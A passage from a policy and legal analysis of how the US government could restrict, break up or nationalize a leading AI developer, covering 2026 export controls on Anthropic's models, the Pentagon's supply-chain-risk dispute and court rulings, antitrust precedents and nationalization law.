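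It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets text back but never receives the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access, suggesting that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it went beyond the law.

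The government lifted the restrictions before that case produced a ruling. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to the model (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Anthropic announced that the controls were over. The company restored worldwide access by 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

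When the controls ended, Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to assign research teams to make sure that the models did not conflict with government priorities. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The government thus gained influence over future models within two weeks.

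Anthropic had particular reasons to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had just filed to go public. Bove points out that open conflict with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off its models at will, could have obstructed the share sale. A developer that paid for its data centres from its own profits might have held out longer.

### Executive Order 14409 and the licensing debate

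The export letter came ten days after the White House promised a cooperative approach. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

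OpenAI followed a version of this process on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic. It had shown officials what its GPT-5.6 models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" and the best way to make the models more widely available in the coming weeks. OpenAI hoped to help the administration develop a repeatable process for later models.

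Lawfare's article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The June letter to Anthropic is the most direct evidence, because it required a licence. OpenAI's case is less clear because the company acted on a request, but it did so two weeks after a close competitor had lost its two best products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. OpenAI had therefore seen a refused request lead to a compulsory order, and could hardly treat its own request as optional.

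The executive order disclaims licensing, and a developer that ignores a voluntary framework breaks no law. The Commerce Department relied on separate export rules and was responding to a particular reported flaw, whereas a licensing law would make every release without permission illegal, even if officials had no complaint about the model. But a company may still not feel free to refuse, because the export letter showed that officials could stop a release they disliked, and the executive order did nothing to limit that power.

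Under a formal licensing law, developers would at least know which tests their models had to pass and how to appeal a refusal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026), so outsiders cannot check whether officials treat all companies alike. Mayer Brown suggests a more open alternative within export law, in which the department would publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

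Because the system is informal, officials can apply it quickly to a new kind of model, without waiting for Congress. It is also easy to abandon, since a later president who wanted less oversight could stop asking for early access without a vote by legislators.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The earlier order arose because the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, objected to limits on what its own forces could do with Anthropic's models, whereas the Commerce Department feared that foreigners could do too much with them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon dispute in detail.

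US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

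At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Donald Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with the company. Agencies started to comply that day. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and on 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.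 The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within a week.

After these announcements, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Anthropic's products posed a supply-chain risk, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove them. The supporting analysis was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, that operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

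Michael's emails are hard to reconcile with his warning. On 4 March, two days after he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, each with its own definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic filed challenges in separate courts on 9 March because Congress had reserved cases under the newer law for the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

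| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more generally, including software embedded in other products |
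| Advance notice to the supplier | The law does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Result by late 2026 | A San Francisco judge set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by 2–1 |

Under both laws, the official must also find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. It blocked the designation under § 3252 and the directives Trump and Hegseth had posted. The injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

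At the hearing, the government's lawyers also conceded that contractors could keep using Anthropic's products for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They even agreed that § 3252 would not stop a contractor with an ordinary licence from using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. Hegseth had threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor, but the law behind his threat covered only a small part of that business.

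On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and that it had denied Anthropic a hearing before imposing the penalty. She also found that the designation did not comply with § 3252, because Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk and the Pentagon had not explained in the record which milder measures it had considered. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

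Her ruling relied partly on how Claude works. Michael had described a "black box" that might give a hostile company hidden access. Undisputed evidence showed that a model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An update means training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using it. The government stopped relying on the claim about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, which left only its distrust of the company.

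Lin also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the military, and officials were later working with the company on uses for its Mythos model. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the other case, disagreed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

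### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

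Together, the two rulings let other agencies keep using Claude and let defence contractors use it for anything except their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology. The standard contract clause makes contractors do much of the enforcement. A&O Shearman explains that they must look for the excluded products in work covered by the clause, report any use within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten.

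On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. In the majority's view, the argument over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

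The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Under § 4713, a supply-chain risk exists if someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority used dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" means to arrange or control something skilfully and "deny" means to decline to allow it. On this reading, neither word implies a bad motive, so a company that openly trains its model to refuse a task for ethical reasons can be a supply-chain risk.

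Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch" for models already in use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on old versions forever. This is a better argument than Michael's claim about hidden access, since nobody disputes that a developer decides how its next model will behave. But it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, which also train their models to refuse some requests. By this reasoning, the Pentagon could make the same finding about any of them whenever it objected to a contract term.

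The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about the lack of notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, considered the company's response and turned it down on 3 June. The judges held that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference, since Anthropic had made its case and failed. They also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of using less intrusive measures, to avoid the cost and delay of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

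In her dissent, Henderson read the definition's word "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had put its restrictions in its contracts, where the Pentagon could read them. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, finds support for a narrower reading in the law's legislative history. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that a law against foreign spying has become a way to pressure ordinary suppliers.

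The two courts disagreed most sharply about motive. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its speech. The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging the social-media directives, with their attacks on Anthropic's politics and attempted boycott, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under § 4713. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

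On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

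### How far an order can reach

The June shutdown is good evidence that a home state can stop a leading AI product within a day. Anthropic's own staff switched the models off, so no official had to enter a data centre or understand how the models worked. If the company had refused, the government could have threatened prosecution or sent similar orders to the cloud companies that hosted the models. Orders to the hosts would probably have worked too, since they were large firms with known addresses, but this would have taken longer and given the company time to move a copy of the weights. Nobody has yet tested such an order on a frontier developer determined to resist.

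Central control of the hardware also made the shutdown easy. Customers reached Fable 5 over the internet, so closing the service cut off everyone. A locally installed model would be harder to shut down. Evidence in the San Francisco case shows that Anthropic had no way to shut down Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove it. Much of that time was for finding replacements, which were hard for the military to find. Still, a customer who wanted to keep an installed copy could have ignored an order to Anthropic, and the government would have had to find that customer and enforce a separate order.

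The Pentagon's order was less effective at getting the government what it wanted. Hegseth wanted Claude without restrictions, but the power to exclude a supplier cannot make the supplier agree to new terms. Anthropic gave up the business instead. Its largest direct Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, which is less than 0.2% of the company's annual recurring revenue in 2026. The threat to its business with other customers was much more serious. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The San Francisco injunction and the government's concessions removed much of that threat within a month.

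Courts checked the wider boycott but could do little about a short emergency order. Lin's injunction took 17 days, which is quick for a federal court. The government withdrew the June controls after 18 days, but by then it had already obtained Anthropic's promises. A state that can act this fast against a dangerous product can also punish a company whose opinions it dislikes, and the company may settle before any judge has weighed whether the motive was safety or punishment.

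Neither order took away Anthropic's technical lead. The company kept its weights, chips and research results, and it still led Epoch AI's general index in November. The June letter came closest to restricting research, because for two weeks it barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American staff, from using Mythos 5 without a licence. During the shutdown, Anthropic could have moved chips from serving customers to research, although there is no evidence that it did this. If a developer's lead came mainly from AI systems doing research inside the company, a ban on sales would cut its income but leave those systems running. To slow them, an order would have to restrict training or internal use, and officials would need a way to check what was happening inside the data centres.

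## How a leading developer could be broken up

The orders of 2026 left Anthropic's weights, chips and staff in one company, whereas a break-up would divide them among several. Before breaking up a company, the US government must normally persuade a court that the company has violated antitrust law. A judge last ordered the break-up of a major technology company in 2000, when Microsoft was to be split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later.

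### The steps of a monopolization case

Lawsuits to break up a dominant company rest on Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits monopolization. The plaintiff is usually the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a group of states. It must define a market, the set of products that customers treat as substitutes, and then prove that the company has monopoly power in it. An AI developer would argue for a wide market because its share might be 80% of the models that businesses trust with long, unsupervised tasks, but only 30% of all language-model use when open-weight models are included.

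In December 2020, the FTC sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that Meta monopolized "personal social networking". Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC on 18 November 2025, holding that it had to prove a current monopoly, not a past one. By then, people were using Meta's apps largely to watch videos from strangers, and he found that TikTok and YouTube competed for the same attention. An AI market could change at least as much between a complaint and a ruling.

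The next step is to prove exclusionary conduct, which means keeping rivals out by something other than a better product. In the search case against Google, the conduct was exclusive distribution agreements worth more than $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. The advertising technology case was about how Google tied its products together. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* explains that the judge considered the combined effect of Google's actions rather than testing each one separately.

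Google argues in its search appeal that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The government accepts that winning with a better product is lawful but denies that Google's agreements were competition on the merits. A court could therefore have nothing to remedy if an AI developer became dominant entirely through better research. Keeping its best model for its own engineers would probably be lawful too, since the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that US companies generally have no duty to help their rivals. The government would have a stronger case if, for example, the developer had paid cloud companies not to host competing models.

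If the government wins, the judge holds a second trial to choose a remedy. The remedy can be structural, which divides the company, or behavioural, which sets rules for how it does business. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the court in the advertising case accepted that a remedy must end the monopoly, free the market from the illegal conduct, prevent practices likely to create another monopoly and deny the company the benefits of its violation. Either side can then appeal, and the courts may suspend the remedy during the appeal.

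### What past cases achieved

| Case | Complaint | Result | Time from complaint to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | The Supreme Court upheld a split into 34 companies in 1911 | 4½ years |
| AT&T | 1974 | AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 | 9 years |
| Microsoft | 1998 | An appeals court overturned a break-up in 2001, and a judge approved behavioural rules in 2002 | 4½ years |
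| Google (search) | October 2020 | Behavioural remedy in December 2025, with appeals pending | 5 years |
| Meta | December 2020 | The FTC lost in November 2025 and appealed in January 2026 | 5 years |
| Google (advertising) | January 2023 | Behavioural remedy in September 2026, with an appeal pending | 3½ years |

Standard Oil and AT&T were relatively easy to divide. Standard Oil was a holding company that owned shares in dozens of oil businesses, so the court could order it to distribute those shares to its own shareholders. AT&T already provided local service through regional subsidiaries, and it agreed to the split, so it had no reason to spend years appealing.

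Microsoft was a unified company, but Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered it split in two, with one successor to have Windows and the other the remaining products. He issued the order without a proper hearing on remedies. The appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but threw out the break-up, and the next administration no longer asked for one.

Some companies created by break-ups later merged. Exxon and Mobil, both descended from Standard Oil, combined in 1999, and by the end of 2006 AT&T's seven regional companies had become three. These mergers came long after the break-ups and needed government approval, so the state had another chance to object.

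An earlier case against AT&T achieved a lot without breaking up the company. The government sued in 1949 and settled in 1956. The settlement required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents royalty-free and stay out of other industries, according to *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025). Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, much of it at small and medium-sized companies. The settlement also revealed that AT&T had held back inventions such as the answering machine because they might hurt its existing business.

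A court could make a dominant AI developer license its methods, as AT&T had to license its patents. Patents are public, so AT&T's competitors knew what they could ask for. But an AI developer's most valuable methods may be trade secrets that no outsider has heard of, in which case officials would need access to its research records before they could write the order.

### The Google remedies

Google lost both of its cases but kept its whole business. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) instead requires Google to give competitors data about every page in its search index, and some of the user data behind its ranking models, for no more than the cost of supplying it. Competitors can also license Google's search results for five years, which should give them time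 to build their own search engines. They can use these results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year and a shrinking share after that.

The judgment also covers Google's AI products. Google may not require phone makers to install its AI apps to get its app store, and any deal that makes payment depend on distributing those apps must expire within a year. A qualifying competitor may use the shared data to run an AI chatbot. But Google does not have to hand over algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models, which are closer to what an AI company's rivals would want.

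In the advertising case, the government again asked for a break-up, in which Google would sell AdX, its exchange for advertising space, and possibly the software that publishers use to manage their ads. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google must instead make its products work with competing ones, share more auction data and appoint an internal monitor.

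She was concerned about finding a buyer and noted that a sale to an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would need its own antitrust review, according to Digiday. Digiday adds that the courts would almost certainly have suspended a break-up order during the appeals. AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business* reports that she also worried about small publishers who use Google's software for free. She thought AI might transform the industry before the break-up was finished. The government's plan would have taken fifteen years to complete, although the government expected the exchange to have a new owner after about fifteen months, according to the National Law Review.

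The Justice Department answered these concerns by citing internal Google documents as evidence that the split was feasible (Department of Justice). It also warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways outsiders would struggle to detect (ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026)). The same problem would arise with an AI developer. A judge could order it to give competitors equal access to its models, but proving that they got slower or slightly worse versions would take considerable expertise.

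None of these cases is over. Google appealed the search ruling on 16 January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) argues that Mehta should have considered whether restoring competition required a ban on Google's payments for default placement. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court had not scheduled one when the government filed its brief on 21 October.

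Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Google has also appealed in the advertising case. In September, the Justice Department was still considering whether to challenge the court's refusal to order a break-up. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a major technology company. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

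### What a court would divide

A court could divide an AI developer vertically, by separating its models from its data centres or from the products that use the models. This would stop the company from favouring its own coding tool over a competitor's, but one firm would still have the best model. To create competition between models, the court would have to divide the company horizontally, into two or more successors, each of which develops and sells its own models.

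The weights are the easiest part to divide because, unlike an oil refinery, they can be copied. Each successor could have a full copy of every model, including unreleased ones, so the two would start out with identical products. But a thief could target either company, and the weights would be only as safe as the company with worse security kept them.

Compute also divides fairly well, because a large developer uses many data centres and rents some of them from cloud companies. A judge could assign whole sites and leases to each successor. But with half the chips, each successor would need about six months for a training run that took the original company three, unless it bought more chips. The two successors might also depend on the same suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that customers can choose among several models that all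 rely on one cloud provider or chip maker. A cloud company that served both successors could favour one of them.

Research staff are much harder to divide. A court can assign employment contracts, but it cannot make people stay. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. If most of the best researchers wanted to keep working together, one successor could end up with nearly all of them. The court could bar the successors from recruiting from each other for a few years, but the researchers could still leave for a third company.

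A developer's unpublished methods could be only partly copied. Each successor could have the code, the training data and the records of past experiments, but some knowledge exists only in people's heads and would go wherever they went. Google's exemption from sharing its algorithms suggests that judges are reluctant to give trade secrets to competitors. They might object less to copying secrets between two successors with the same shareholders, since those shareholders would lose nothing at the moment of the split.

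A court could divide contracts and user data between the successors, but customers might not accept the result. A bank that had approved one company's security might refuse to have its account moved to another. The court could give both successors copies of past conversations, but the users never agreed to a second company having them. In the Google search case, the government has to decide on privacy safeguards before the company shares any user data, and the company then has up to six months to put them in place. Only one successor could keep the original name, which could be worth a great deal in a consumer market.

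A court could break up a developer without finding a buyer by giving existing shareholders stock in each successor, as happened with Standard Oil. A suitable buyer might be hard to find, because few companies could afford half of a developer worth a trillion dollars, and several that could, such as Google and Microsoft, are already large AI companies. But the same people would then own both successors and might prefer that they not compete too hard, so the judge would probably also have to require separate boards and make the largest shareholders choose one company to own stock in.

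### Whether one successor would lead again

If AI systems did most of the research, a leading developer would be easier to break up in one respect. A court could order the models copied for each successor, so it would matter less where the human staff went. Two successors with the same weights, code and number of chips would start out almost exactly equal.

The successors might not stay level for long. Suppose that one started with a 10% advantage because it had a slightly better data centre or kept a few more large customers, and that the gap between them, measured on a logarithmic scale, then doubled every year, as in Sytsma's "development flywheel". Its advantage would grow to 21% after one year and 46% after two. It would be more than twice as advanced as the other after three years, and more than four times as advanced after four years.

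This is only an illustration, since Sytsma modelled whole economies, and two companies that had recently been one would understand each other's work unusually well. If copying closed gaps faster than research opened them, as in his "scaling wall", the 10% advantage would fade without court intervention. The long-term result of a break-up therefore depends mostly on whether leads reinforce themselves, and much less on how carefully the court divides the chips.

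A court could try to keep the successor companies evenly matched by requiring them to share research results or by limiting how much compute the larger one could buy. Sharing would make them less independent, and a limit on compute would hold back the more successful company even if it had done nothing wrong. Without such measures, the government might have to bring a second case and prove exclusionary conduct again.

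Even a split that lasted only a year or two could be useful, because customers and the government would have two suppliers of the most advanced AI, and neither could stop serving them without losing business to the other. But the split would halve the resources behind the leading research programme. If the lead came from scale, a competitor, possibly one in another country, could overtake both successors.

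### Merger control and the EU's gatekeeper rules

Governments can also prevent some concentration by blocking acquisitions. Under the Clayton Act, the US government can block an acquisition that may substantially reduce competition, without proving that the buyer is already a monopolist. Companies must report large deals in advance and usually wait 30 days before completing them. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and let both go ahead, but later spent five years in court trying to reverse them.

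Merger control does little about a developer that grows through its own research. Companies can also avoid a conventional takeover, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its models. British regulators decided they could review the deal as a merger, and then cleared it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 applies to "gatekeepers", which are very large companies whose platforms connect businesses with consumers. The European Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper without proving that it has broken the law. The company must follow fixed rules, such as a ban on ranking its own products above those of competitors. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and after repeated violations the Commission can order structural changes. As adopted, the Act covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud services, but it has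 no separate category for AI models. It may therefore apply to a developer's consumer assistant but not to the model it uses for research.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law also limits cooperation between developers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and in 2026 several developers wanted to cooperate on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed at a briefing that by September the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September.

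Nine days later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Subscribers to a steadily improving service do lose something if its makers agree to improve it more slowly, whatever their reasons.

The proposed antitrust exemptions differ in scope. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a narrow one for developers that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. The companies sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which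 the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Sharing a warning about a new jailbreak leaves every company free to compete, so it poses little antitrust risk. An agreement to delay new models carries more risk because it restricts what customers can buy and could preserve the relative positions of the companies that signed it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The companies' defenders can reply that a slowdown would help competitors outside the agreement catch up, which a company interested only in dominance would not want. That reply is weaker if the exemption comes with safety rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

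Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement by issuing a business review letter. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

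One of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court refused to consider that defence. Developers that agreed to delay their models for safety would face the same objection. Another expert preferred regulation in advance. If a law set the pace of development, the companies could slow down without agreeing with each other to do so.

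## How a developer could be nationalized

Nationalization puts a developer's models under government control, whereas a break-up leaves them under private control. The government may own the company or only direct what it does. Either way, it does not have to prove an antitrust offence, so it could act against a developer that became dominant simply by doing better research. In the United States, it would need a law authorizing the takeover and, in most cases, enough money to pay the owners.

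### Degrees of control

| Form of control | What the government gains | US example |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory priority contract | Its orders come before those of other customers | In 2020 President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators |
| Officials inside the company | Daily knowledge of what the company is doing | Federal inspectors work permanently at nuclear power plants |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and sometimes votes | The government took about 10% of Intel in 2025 |
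| Seizure of assets | Use of the facilities, while the owners keep their title | The government ran the railways from December 1917 to March 1920 |
| Full ownership | Control and profits, along with the debts | The government owned most of Conrail, a freight railway assembled from bankrupt lines, from 1976 to 1987 |

The Cairo Review expects the US government to tighten its control over developers in stages, and to consider a formal takeover only if lesser measures failed or a crisis occurred. The tests that Anthropic agreed to in June 2026 fit the first stage, in which the government gathers information. The export-control letter fits the second, in which developers need the government's permission.

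Gradual control is easier for a government than outright nationalization because it requires little or no compensation and can give officials early access to models and a say over releases without making them run a company. The leading laboratories are also hard to separate from other businesses. Google's laboratory shares chips and products with a search company worth trillions of dollars, and Anthropic depends on cloud companies that also serve its competitors. According to the Cairo Review, the most likely result is an industry like defence manufacturing, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis.

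This forecast assumes that lesser measures will satisfy the government. They did not satisfy the Pentagon, which could exclude Anthropic but could not make it supply Claude without restrictions. The Cairo Review names four events that might lead the government to go further: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that regulators learned about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

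### What US law allows

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when the United States was rearming for the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

The Defense Production Act works best for goods that a company already makes. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not sell, or an order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. When Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, the company could have replied that it had never sold the military an unrestricted Claude. No court has ruled on that argument. The Biden administration used the act more modestly in 2023, to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.

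The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A 1948 provision, now part of the Military Selective Service Act, still permits the president to take over and operate a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether those words include a model that answers questions over a network. Even if they did, the government would operate the facility without owning it, and would owe the owner compensation for using it.

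The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property and block transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. It applies to property in which a foreigner has an interest, so a president could use it to stop a developer's deal with a foreign investor. It does not allow the president to take ownership of an American company. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who were involved.

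On 8 April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills without a statute authorizing it. Little changed inside the mills, because the companies' presidents kept running them for the government. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to seize the mills. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

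Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided. A president who seized a whole AI developer today could not count on having the strongest authority, because none of these laws clearly permits it. A new statute authorizing the seizure would change that. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave a federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it, though the government had already paid for most of that industry.

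Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, and he could then give them back. An unlawful seizure of an AI developer would be harder to undo, because officials could copy the model weights on the first day and the company could never be sure that they had deleted every copy.

### The ownership proposals of 2026

In 2026 several politicians suggested that the government become a shareholder instead. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold the shares and use the voting rights to block decisions that harmed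 the public.

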